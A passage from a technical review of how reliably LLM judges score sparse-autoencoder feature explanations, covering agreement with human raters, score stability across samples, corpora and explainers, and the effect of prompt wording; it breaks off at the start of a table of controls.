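In a prediction task, these mistakes show up when the predictions are compared with the recorded activations, but ratings like those in ScopeSAE involve no such comparison. If GPT-4o and a person both give a feature a 5, they find the same top passages convincing, but the pattern may not hold for the rest of the feature's activations.

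### How precise are the checks?

Most of these studies are small. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the correlations between human and LLM scores, assuming that the features are independent:

| Study | Features | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues, author 1 | 40 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Liu and colleagues, author 2 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
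| Jin and colleagues, lowest | 30 | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.81 |
| Jin and colleagues, highest | 30 | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.93 |

The intervals for Jin and colleagues' lowest and highest annotators overlap, so the difference between the two annotators could be due to chance. The intervals also leave out variation between raters. Each study had one to three raters, so we learn little about how well the LLM would agree with other people.

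*RouterInterp* (2026), which explains how models built from several specialised subnetworks choose between them, gave two people and an LLM the same yes-or-no task. This design is good because it measures human agreement as well as the LLM's. The paper found no significant difference between the two and describes the LLM as at least as consistent as a human rater. However, with only two people judging each example, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so the LLM could still be somewhat worse.

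*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares 16 participants with an LLM on only two neurons. The LLM did better overall, although seven participants beat it at recognising images on which the neuron was completely inactive. The study would need to test more neurons to show whether this result holds in general, because adding participants would only make the result for these two neurons more precise.

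### What a successful check justifies

High agreement with human judges justifies using the same LLM judge, with the same prompt, on the same kind of feature. Changing the judge can change the agreement a lot. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, compared with 0.84 for Claude.

A judge may also behave differently after a small change to the task. Paulo and Belrose tried a version of the intruder task in which all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it more or less strongly than the others. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating intruder among the strongest passages 51% of the time. When the intruder activated the feature strongly and the others weakly, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. It may have taken the strongest passage for the clearest example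 of the feature. No human judges did this version, so we can't infer from the high human agreement on the original task whether people would make the same mistake.

Agreement between LLM and human judges needs to be checked separately for each quality they rate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares human and LLM ratings of circuit explanations. When they rated whether an agent had a sound plan for testing its explanation, kappa between humans and LLMs was only 0.48. The human annotators also agreed less with each other about this quality, which limits how well any judge could match them. The researchers kept the rating for qualitative analysis but left it out of their benchmark's official scores.

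The sample of features also limits the result. Zeng and colleagues kept only features that activated strongly in at least four contexts, and they showed GPT-4o only the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Their check supports using GPT-4o to rate the clarity of the pattern in those passages. Using it for rarer features, or for passages with weaker activations, would require another comparison with human judges.

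## How much do the texts, samples and models used change the score?

A judge that agrees with people on one set of passages and explanations may give different scores when the passages or explanations change. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the scores change. They used features from two subject models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual one. In each experiment they changed one part of the procedure:

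| Experiment | Versions compared | What was new in each version |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code | Explanation and passages |
| Draw | Five samples of 10 passages from the feature's top 100 | Explanation and passages |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini | Explanation |
| Paraphrase | The original explanation and three rewordings | Wording of the explanation |

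They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and ended up with between 159 and 267. Gemini Flash scored everything by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, the measure from FADE. The table shows the ICC, the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| Experiment | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
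| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, scores changed little when an explanation was reworded but a lot when new passages were sampled. The ICC for simulation scores was near zero, so a feature's score on one draw of passages barely predicts its score on the next. Puri and colleagues report that their FADE scores vary widely, and attribute this to hard-to-interpret features and the quality of the descriptions. Some of the variation could also come from the passages they sampled.

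### What changes with a new draw

The explainer wrote a new explanation for each draw, so a change in score could come from the explanation or from the passages used to score it. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the changes to the scoring passages, because explanations from different draws were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 for Pythia and 0.88 for Apertus.

Those similarities are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because explanations with little in common can still score high. Depending on the corpus, the explanations of one Apertus feature were about titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions or assembly code, but their average similarity was still 0.81.

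For a Pythia feature that responds to algebra, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variables. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Differences between the explanations are very unlikely to have caused such large changes.

However, much of the change was not specific to this feature. The average scores over all features also moved from draw to draw:

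| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.629 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.616 | 0.601 |

If the researchers had sampled independently for each feature, the simulation averages would have a standard error of only about 0.02. Instead, the averages differ by up to 0.65 and rank in the same order for both models, so something must have affected all the features in a draw together. The random seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's list of top passages, making some draws harder for every feature.

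Subtracting each draw's average from the algebra feature's scores leaves 0.05, 0.46, −0.02, −0.09 and −0.05. Four of the five draws now nearly agree.

The shared shifts also lower the published ICCs, because the ICC version used to compare draws counts them as noise. From the published averages and standard deviations, we estimate that removing the shifts would raise the simulation ICC to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. These values are still very poor, so simulation also ranks the features differently on each draw. A shared shift doesn't matter to someone choosing features within one draw, but it could easily make one paper's SAE look better than another's.

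### Stable averages and changing top tens

Van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring features stay the same. They take the top k features from two runs and compute the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They then divide this by the value expected for random lists, which they calculate as

k / (2N − k)

where N is the number of features. The result is called the lift.

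Suppose two runs each score 100 features and their top tens share four. Sixteen features are on at least one list, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25. The value for random lists is 10/190, or about 0.053, which corresponds to one shared feature. The lift is therefore 4.75. Two identical lists would have a lift of 19 here, but 49 if the runs had scored 250 features, so it helps to convert a lift back into the number of shared features.

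Across the five draws on Apertus, the average detection score stayed between 0.599 and 0.604, so the test would look highly reproducible to a researcher who checked only the averages. But the ten highest-scoring features were mostly different after each draw, and the top-ten lists overlapped no more than random lists would (a lift of 0.99).

Some of this turnover comes from ties. Detection used up to ten activating passages and ten others. Every detection score that van der Ben and colleagues print for a single feature is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. With so few values, many features must share a score, so the top ten depends on how the researcher breaks ties.

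Ties may also explain why the top ten can change even when the ICC is high. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini Flash as the explainer on Pythia, the ICC for detection was 0.75, which counts as good, but the lift was only 2.56, so the two top tens shared about one feature.

### When a low ICC doesn't mean more noise

The ICC also depends on how much the features differ, and their detection scores were much more spread out in some experiments than in others. The noise can be estimated as

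noise = spread × √(1 − ICC)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores. For detection, this gives:

| Experiment | ICC, Pythia | Spread | Noise | ICC, Apertus | Spread | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Paraphrase | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A new draw added about as much noise to detection scores as a new paraphrase did. The ICCs differ so much because scores varied far more between features in the paraphrase experiment. If scores had varied as much between features in the draw experiment, with the same noise as before, the ICCs for draws would have been about 0.79 and 0.91.

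The same explanation doesn't hold for simulation. Even without the shared shifts, the noise from a new draw was about 0.25 for Pythia and 0.28 for Apertus, compared with 0.12 for a paraphrase on both models. One likely reason is that the scorer gave only one number per text. If simulation used about 20 texts per feature, as detection did, a correlation between unrelated numbers would have a standard error of about 0.23.

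### Paraphrases and the failure of fuzzing

The paraphrase experiment is the best controlled of the four because the researchers scored every version on the same passages. Its one weakness, which they acknowledge, is that Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and may have produced wordings that it scores alike. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICCs on Pythia stayed close to the original results for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87), but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

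Fuzzing's low ICCs may come from a judge that was mostly guessing, since the average fuzzing scores were all between 0.51 and 0.57 and guessing would give 0.50. Such a judge would give unstable scores whatever the wording of the explanation. This is simpler than Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing responds to an explanation's wording and not its meaning. Paulo and colleagues had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with a different judge and different SAEs, so the low ICCs are good evidence against Van der Ben and colleagues' version of fuzzing but weaker evidence against the method in general.

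### Explanations that change with the corpus

Researchers knew before SAEs became popular that a neuron can seem to mean different things in different corpora. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

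Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the individual sets of ten sentences from neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. This average probably comes from far fewer than the 25 neurons the paper mentions, because its table has only 25 sets of sentences in total across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, and those from different corpora differ enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The top sentences from one corpus may therefore resemble each other because their activations are close together, even if the neuron doesn't represent what they share. Some annotators also saw patterns more readily than others, with one recording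 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

A mixed corpus may help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and argues that a neuron's behaviour is more meaningful if it is consistent across several of them. It also acknowledges that the illusion could return if all of a neuron's top examples came from one kind of text.

Van der Ben and colleagues found similar changes in SAE features. Given text from the Pile, Gemini Flash explained one Pythia feature as descriptions of products, services or technical processes. Given Wikipedia text, it explained the same feature as disclosures, revelations or directives, and the simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. The explainer described another feature as bacteria and infections, but as computer viruses when given code. That feature's simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88.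 Both explanations could be right if the feature represents infection broadly.

A low ICC across corpora can therefore reflect real specialisation. But the lists of the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped no more than random lists, even between the Pile and C4, both of which van der Ben and colleagues describe as general web text. The two corpora may still differ in subject matter, since the Pile is a mixture.

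Changing the corpus also changes the passages. On Pythia, the simulation ICC was 0.03 across corpora and −0.02 across draws from a single corpus, so the change in passages alone could explain the instability. Taking several draws from each corpus would separate the effect of the corpus from that of the passages.

Which features can be scored also depends on the corpus. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile, 215 were active on Wikipedia. On Apertus, requiring ten activating passages per feature would have removed about half of the features. An average over the remaining features describes those that activate more often.

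Average scores can hide these differences. Paulo and colleagues found that their scores changed little when they used another dataset instead of the SAE's training data. Van der Ben and colleagues also found similar average detection scores for Pythia on all four corpora, from 0.66 to 0.69, but the ICC was only 0.15.

### Changing the explainer or the scorer

Explanations from two models of similar ability received similar average scores. On Pythia, explanations by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.74 and 0.75 for simulation, and both averaged 0.64 for detection. Since GPT-4o-mini tends to write more, van der Ben and colleagues also limited both models' explanations to ten words. This lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus but made little difference on Pythia.

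A much larger explainer doesn't necessarily help either. Paulo and colleagues found that scores rose with the size of the explainer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B's. They wrote their prompts for Llama, and note that Claude might have done better with prompts written for it.

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed, but Paulo and colleagues varied it, scoring the same explanations with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models produced similar distributions of fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Simulation requires predicting an activation for every token, which is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so a stronger model has more room to improve. Smaller scorers gave lower scores even for fuzzing and detection.

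Two scorers can produce similar score distributions and still favour different features. The evidence on whether they favour the same ones comes from other tasks and is mixed. LLMs' scores agreed well in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test but less closely in the study by Liu and colleagues. For simulation, detection and fuzzing, researchers still need to change the scorer while keeping the explanations and passages fixed, then report the ICC and the overlap of the top features.

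### Do these choices outweigh the SAE's architecture?

Van der Ben and colleagues go further, claiming that scoring choices cause more variation than SAE design. They compared three designs on each model. The standard one penalises large activations, BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka uses nested groups of features that can each reconstruct the input.

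To compare the sources of variation, they treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each term's share is its estimated variation divided by the total. In the paper's table, for simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variation, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%. The architecture's largest share is 15%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounts for 46%.

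The exact percentages are doubtful. The draw accounts for 59% of the variance in the main text but 50% in the table. The table's shares also add up to about 100% without the stable differences between features, although the formula includes these differences in the total. The table also has a column for paraphrases, but the formula has no term for them.

The comparison itself also favours the claim. It sets the sum of four sources of variation in scoring against one source from the SAE. The researchers could track the same feature as each scoring choice changed, but they could only compare averages between architectures because each SAE has its own features. Averaging over 250 features cancels most of the noise in individual scores but preserves a real difference between architectures.

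Three architectures are also too few to estimate how much scores vary between architectures in general. If the architectures' effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three values runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate. The SAEs for Apertus also differed in the number of active features per token as well as in design, with about 4,000 for the standard SAE and about 160 for BatchTopK.

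Most experiments changed one choice and kept the rest at their usual settings. This partly crossed design can't show whether, for example, a new draw matters more with a weaker explainer, so Van der Ben and colleagues call their estimates approximate. They don't claim that the result holds for other scorers, layers or architectures.

The average scores support their practical warning better than the percentages do. On Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 for detection, while Matryoshka averaged 0.619 and the standard SAE 0.618. BatchTopK's lead is about 0.7 standard deviations, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Van der Ben and colleagues report. They describe all the differences between architectures on Apertus as small, but 0.7 is closer to what they call a large effect (0.8) than a small one (0.2).

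But BatchTopK averaged 0.617 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The two experiments may have used different kinds of features, or features with different numbers of activating passages. The gap between this SAE's two averages is as large as the gap between it and the other architectures within one experiment. Someone comparing a 0.70 from one paper with a 0.62 from another could easily mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the architectures.

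### The stability check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking that scores are stable before interpreting them. The researcher repeats the scoring several times while changing one factor, by default the draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top features is at least 2. Five draws on Pythia took 5,970 LLM calls and about six hours.

The check would detect a ranking that depends on the sample. In the draw experiment, none of the four metrics reached an ICC of 0.5 on either model. But the threshold for lift is far too low for studying particular features. With 250 features, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share only 0.8 features on average.

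The ICC threshold has the opposite problem, because a precise test can fail it when the features' scores are very similar, as may have happened with detection here. Reporting the noise in each score alongside the ICC would show when this happens. The check also can't catch a mistake that repeats in every run. For example, the explanation "the word 'stop'" would pass if every sample of texts left out bus stops.

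The accompanying checklist has five items:

| Item | What to report | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text | Comparing scores on code with scores on web text |
| Sampling | Number of activating passages and how the researchers chose them | A test that uses only the top passages |
| Draws | Number of independent draws | A ranking based on a single sample |
| Explainer | Model and version | A higher score that comes from a better explainer |
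| Stability | ICC or lift | Stable averages that hide a changing order |

The list leaves out the scorer and its prompt, the formula, and the choice of non-activating passages. Any of these can change a score, so two papers could match on every item on it and still have scores that aren't comparable.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows why the details matter even when a paper uses a standard test. It names the corpus, the explainer and scorer (both Qwen3-32B), and the number of passages of each kind, and says that its prompts follow SAEBench's defaults. But it lists ten scoring passages sampled in proportion to activation and two random ones, while SAEBench uses two sampled in proportion to activation and ten random ones. If this description is accurate, a judge that answered "yes" to all 14 passages would score at least 0.86. The same judge would score 0.29 on SAEBench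 if none of the random passages activated the feature.

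## How does the wording of the prompt change an LLM judge's verdicts?

Researchers who score features automatically can reword the explainer's instructions, the explanation, or the judge's instructions. Rewording the explainer's instructions leads to different explanations for the judge to score. Van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording the explanation while keeping its meaning made little difference to most scores, except for fuzzing. Rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdicts even if the explanation and the passages stay the same.

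### The explainer's instructions

Lee and colleagues tested OpenAI's original format and four alternatives for the prompt that shows the explainer a neuron's top passages. The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, and the explainers were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct scored the explanations by simulation. Five of the authors also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them, giving 240 evaluations per explainer.

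| What the explainer reads | Simulation, GPT-3.5 | Simulation, GPT-4 | Human rating, GPT-3.5 | Human rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token and its activation per line (original) | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Text with the most active tokens in brackets | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and a list | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
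| Brackets and a list with activations | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, every new format beat the original on both measures. The plain list raised the simulation score by 0.04, about ten times the standard error of either average. With GPT-4, the differences were too small to be significant. A stronger explainer is apparently less affected by prompt format, so a result about format may not hold for a newer model.

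In the original format, people rated GPT-4's explanations much higher than GPT-3.5's (4.37 against 3.49), but the two models' simulation scores were almost identical. The simulator may have been too weak to use the extra detail in GPT-4's explanations.

Lee and colleagues also tested the formats on 19 "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns with known correct explanations. The plain list raised the average similarity between the generated and correct explanations from 0.842 to 0.850 with GPT-3.5 and from 0.856 to 0.866 with GPT-4. The standard errors were about 0.005, so these gains could be due to chance.

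### Three prompts for judges

LLM judges receive quite different instructions, even in studies that all describe their results as interpretability scores. The table compares the fuzzing prompt of Paulo and colleagues, the SAEBench test of Karvonen and colleagues and the ScopeSAE rubric of Zeng and colleagues:

| | Fuzzing | SAEBench | ScopeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | In the prompt | In the prompt | The judge writes its own |
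| Passages | 5, some with wrong marks | 14, most of them random | The feature's top passages |
| Information about activations | Marked tokens | None | Active token and its activation |
| Question | Is every marked token correct? | Which passages activate the feature? | How consistent is the pattern? |
| Answer | A 0 or 1 for each passage | A prediction for each passage | A description, a type and a score from 1 to 5 |

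The fuzzing prompt requires the marked text to "strongly represent" the feature but doesn't define "strongly". Paulo and colleagues also score explanations on passages with weak activations, and a judge that takes the word literally may reject some of these. The prompt includes worked examples and allows only the list of verdicts as output, so the judge can't write out its reasoning.

The fuzzing judge must also reject a passage if even one marked token doesn't fit. Suppose it accepts each correctly marked token with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It accepts 95% of correct passages with one marked token, but only 77% (0.95⁵) of those with five. If the prompt asked whether most of the marked tokens fit, the judge would accept over 99% of the passages with five. The word "every" in the prompt therefore lowers the scores of features that activate on several tokens per passage.

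ScopeSAE's judge describes the feature in one sentence and classifies it before giving a score. This lets the judge reason a little, but a poor description could influence the score. The rubric also counts exceptions without adjusting for the number of passages. A clear pattern with two exceptions gets a 4 whether the judge saw 20 passages or four, the study's minimum.

### Shifting the threshold for "yes"

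A prompt can ask the judge to answer "yes" only if a passage clearly fits the explanation, or whenever it could fit. The second wording is laxer, and should lead the judge to accept more passages of both kinds. The invented example below shows detection results for five features, each with 100 activating and 100 other passages:

| Feature | Activating and other passages accepted, strict prompt | Accuracy | Activating and other passages accepted, lax prompt | Accuracy |
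|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 and 2 | 0.89 | 96 and 6 | 0.95 |
| B | 60 and 4 | 0.78 | 84 and 12 | 0.86 |
| C | 40 and 6 | 0.67 | 70 and 20 | 0.75 |
| D | 85 and 5 | 0.90 | 95 and 35 | 0.80 |
| E | 60 and 0 | 0.80 | 92 and 0 | 0.96 |

For A, B and C, the lax prompt raises every score but keeps the order the same, so a researcher choosing the best of the three would pick the same feature with either prompt. However, their average rises from 0.78 to 0.85. If two papers used different prompts, readers could mistake this difference for an improvement in the SAE.

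D and E change places under the lax prompt. Suppose D's explanation is "words related to change", which a generous judge can connect with almost any passage. The lax prompt then adds many more wrong acceptances than correct ones. E, the "stop" feature, has the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", but 40 of its activating passages contain "can't stop" instead. The strict judge rejects all 40, while the lax judge accepts 32. This raises E's score to 0.96 and hides the fact that its explanation is too narrow.

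The effect also depends on the mix of passages. With SAEBench's four activating passages and ten others, the same acceptance rates would give A, B and C scores of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.79 under the strict prompt, and 0.95, 0.87 and 0.77 under the lax one. The wording makes very little difference here because the lax prompt's extra wrong acceptances lower the scores more when most passages don't activate the feature.

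### Labels, neighbouring passages and chance

A judge may respond to the name of a category as well as its definition. ScopeSAE's fourth type is labeled "Token-level / syntactic / noise" and covers punctuation, numbers and fragments. A feature that activates only on commas belongs to this type, and its clear pattern should earn a 5. But the judge might score it lower after putting it in a category whose name includes "noise". The human check could easily fail to detect this, because the annotators used the same labels.

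When one prompt contains several passages, the judge's verdict on each can also depend on the others. For example, a judge might rank passages perfectly but always accept the top two out of five. If half of all passages activate the feature and the researchers group them at random, some groups will contain four activating passages and others none, so the judge's expected accuracy is only 0.81. The fuzzing prompt discourages accepting a fixed number with the instruction that all, none or some of the examples could be correct.

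The order of the passages can matter too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better, then asked again with the answers swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Shuffling the passages, as Paulo and colleagues and SAEBench do, prevents a preference for early positions from always favouring activating passages, but that preference can still add noise.

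In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. This shows that formatting can have a large effect, but the figure is a poor estimate for current judges, which are much stronger than that older model.

Finally, a judge can respond differently to the same prompt. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested this by having the simulator Jev score the same inputs again. In two tests, only 6.5% and 9.8% of the token predictions were identical, but the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.997 and 0.995, so nearly all the changes must have been tiny. Differences this small have little effect on a simulation score, but they could reverse a yes-or-no verdict on a borderline passage.

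### Evidence from other annotation tasks

Few studies have directly tested how the judge's instructions affect feature scores. The best recent evidence comes from work in which LLMs sort other kinds of text into categories. It shows which effects are possible, but they may be larger or smaller for feature scoring.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared two versions of a codebook, the written instructions for assigning categories. The more detailed version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Three people and 13 LLMs classified the same texts with both versions. With the detailed version, agreement between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the people. Practice may explain part of the people's improvement, but not the LLMs' if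 each prompt started afresh. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the detailed version, so a longer rubric could help some LLM judges but make smaller ones less reliable.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how LLMs react when a user pushes back, found a similar benefit. Six LLMs classified 198 transcripts using either a simple set of marker rules or a full codebook. Their agreement with the author's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 to 0.81 with the rules and 0.84 to 0.91 with the codebook. The improvement can be attributed to the instructions because the models and transcripts were the same. But the author also wrote the codebook, so the result shows that it conveyed the author's judgments well, not that those judgments were right.

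Repeated runs of one model can agree well even when different models don't. In *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same model averaged 0.78 to 0.91 on a shared codebook, depending on the model. Between models, it was only 0.66 to 0.72. A researcher who reran only one judge would have missed most of this disagreement. Two blank answers count as agreement in these alphas, and the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the items blank when they used codebooks they had written themselves.

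Disagreement between models depends heavily on how clear the categories are. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), seven LLMs classified the format of 1,097 laboratory tests, and every pair had a kappa above 0.9. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), LLMs labelled descriptions of rituals for synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching together, and did worse on categories that people also found hard to agree on. The question "Is this pattern clear?" leaves much more to the judge than "Does this passage contain the word 'stop'?", which resembles the laboratory task.

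Average scores can agree closely even when individual verdicts don't. Three LLMs in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) used the same prompt to place 6,858 quotations in seven categories. Their agreement on single quotations had an alpha of 0.76, but their scores for whole articles correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. Averaging helps feature scores less when they rest on only a few verdicts, such as the 14 in SAEBench. It also doesn't remove a bias that affects every passage for the same feature.

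### One codebook, seven LLMs

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter when the wording is fixed. Seven LLMs classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, using the same codebook, the same worked examples and the text of each paper. Each LLM assigned both the paper's method and the language of its claim to one of three levels: observing a correlation, intervening on the network, or establishing what would have happened in a counterfactual case. A claim counted as potentially stronger than the evidence if its level was higher than the method's.

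| Model | Claims potentially stronger than the evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

The highest rate is nearly twice the lowest, although the instructions were identical. The models agreed better about methods (alpha 0.66) than about the language of claims (0.56). All seven chose the same level for 70% of the methods but only 34% of the claims. Methods were probably easier to agree on because a paper usually states whether it changed the network's activations, while a judge has to decide how strong a claim is when it uses a word such as "encodes".

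Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. By the checklist, researchers who only observed activations could write "encodes" without overclaiming. A judge could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, depending on which part of the paper it followed.

Joshi and colleagues also tested a narrower change to the coding rules. In the earlier session that produced their main results, Claude Opus 4.5 worked interactively, with human oversight and tools for finding papers, and flagged 53.5% of claims. Reclassifying 12 claims whose wording might be mere convention lowered this to 47.0%. This 6.5-point drop is much smaller than the 31-point range between models, but it comes from changing a single rule, so rewriting the whole codebook might change the results more.

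The same model flagged only 41.9% of claims when it used the fixed prompt. This difference of nearly 12 points can't be attributed to wording alone, because the fixed procedure also removed the tools, the human oversight and the chance to refine the answers.

Researchers can separate the effects of wording from those of the model by running several versions of a prompt on several models. *When Models Disagree* (2026) does this with five wordings and four LLMs, using public comments on a rule change. Each model ran each wording only once, so differences between wordings also include random variation between runs. The study also ran a different prompt ten times on each model, which gives an estimate of random variation, but that estimate may not apply to the prompt with five wordings.

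### What researchers can do about it

The easiest remedy is to publish the full prompt and use it for every SAE. This lets others repeat the measurement and stops a change in wording from looking like a change in the features. But the prompt's biases remain. In the example above, the strict prompt would always favour D and the lax one E. Small differences are therefore risky to interpret even when every SAE gets the same prompt. With 100 features scored per method, ScopeSAE's average was 0.19 points higher than the next best method's. If another wording lowered 19 of ScopeSAE's features by one point and left the other method's scores alone, the lead would disappear.

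Averaging over several reasonable wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them. In the example, D would average 0.85 and E 0.88, close enough that their order is uncertain. Researchers should report the spread between prompts alongside the average, and choose the prompts before seeing the scores. If all the prompts are variations on one lax instruction, the average will still be too high.

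Calibration items, for which researchers already know the right answer, can show whether a prompt is too strict or too lax. For the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", these could include passages about bus stops and passages with "can't stop". A judge should reject both, even though the second kind activates the feature. If it accepts "can't stop", it is correcting the explanation instead of applying it. The items should not appear as examples in the prompt. *Conduct Under Pressure* followed this rule when it tested its codebook on new transcripts. But calibration can't guarantee agreement. Joshi and colleagues gave every model detailed reasoning for five example papers, and the models still disagreed about most claims.

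A prompt can also raise accuracy by hinting at the answers. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* removed statements about how common each category was, along with hints about which one to choose by default. Similarly, if a detection prompt gave the number of activating passages, such as four out of 14, the judge might use that number to score higher even if the explanation was no better.

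Disagreement between judges can help researchers find the parts of a prompt that need rewriting. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had six LLMs classify 6,595 messages from tutoring sessions and calculated the entropy of their votes on each message. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of "yes" votes. It is 1 if the judges split three to three, 0.65 if they split five to one, and 0 if they all agree. Experts then concentrated on the categories with the most disagreement. For feature scoring, a researcher could look for passages that split the judges and check whether the instructions or the explanation caused the split. This would miss any mistake that all the judges make. Models from the same developer may be especially likely to share mistakes. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, the two Claude models agreed more closely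 about the language of claims than any other pair.

Asking judges how confident they are is a less promising way to find doubtful verdicts. The seven LLMs' confidence ratings had an alpha of only 0.11. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged 4.99 out of 5, so they could hardly separate easy claims from hard ones.

Researchers should record the exact version of the judge, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues list a dated version for Claude Sonnet 4, but only general names for some of the other models. Saving the judge's answers lets others check the calculation even after the provider withdraws the model. If a new version has to replace the old one, running both on the same calibration items first would show whether the new judge is stricter.

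## Can a score be high without a good explanation or a trained model?

Even with a clear prompt, a judge can produce a high score for the wrong reason. The way researchers build the test passages may give away the answers, or a feature may be easy to describe although the subject model has learned nothing. To check, researchers replace one part of the procedure with something that shouldn't work, then score again. Four such controls are:

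| Control | What the researcher replaces | What a high score would then mean |
|---|---|---|
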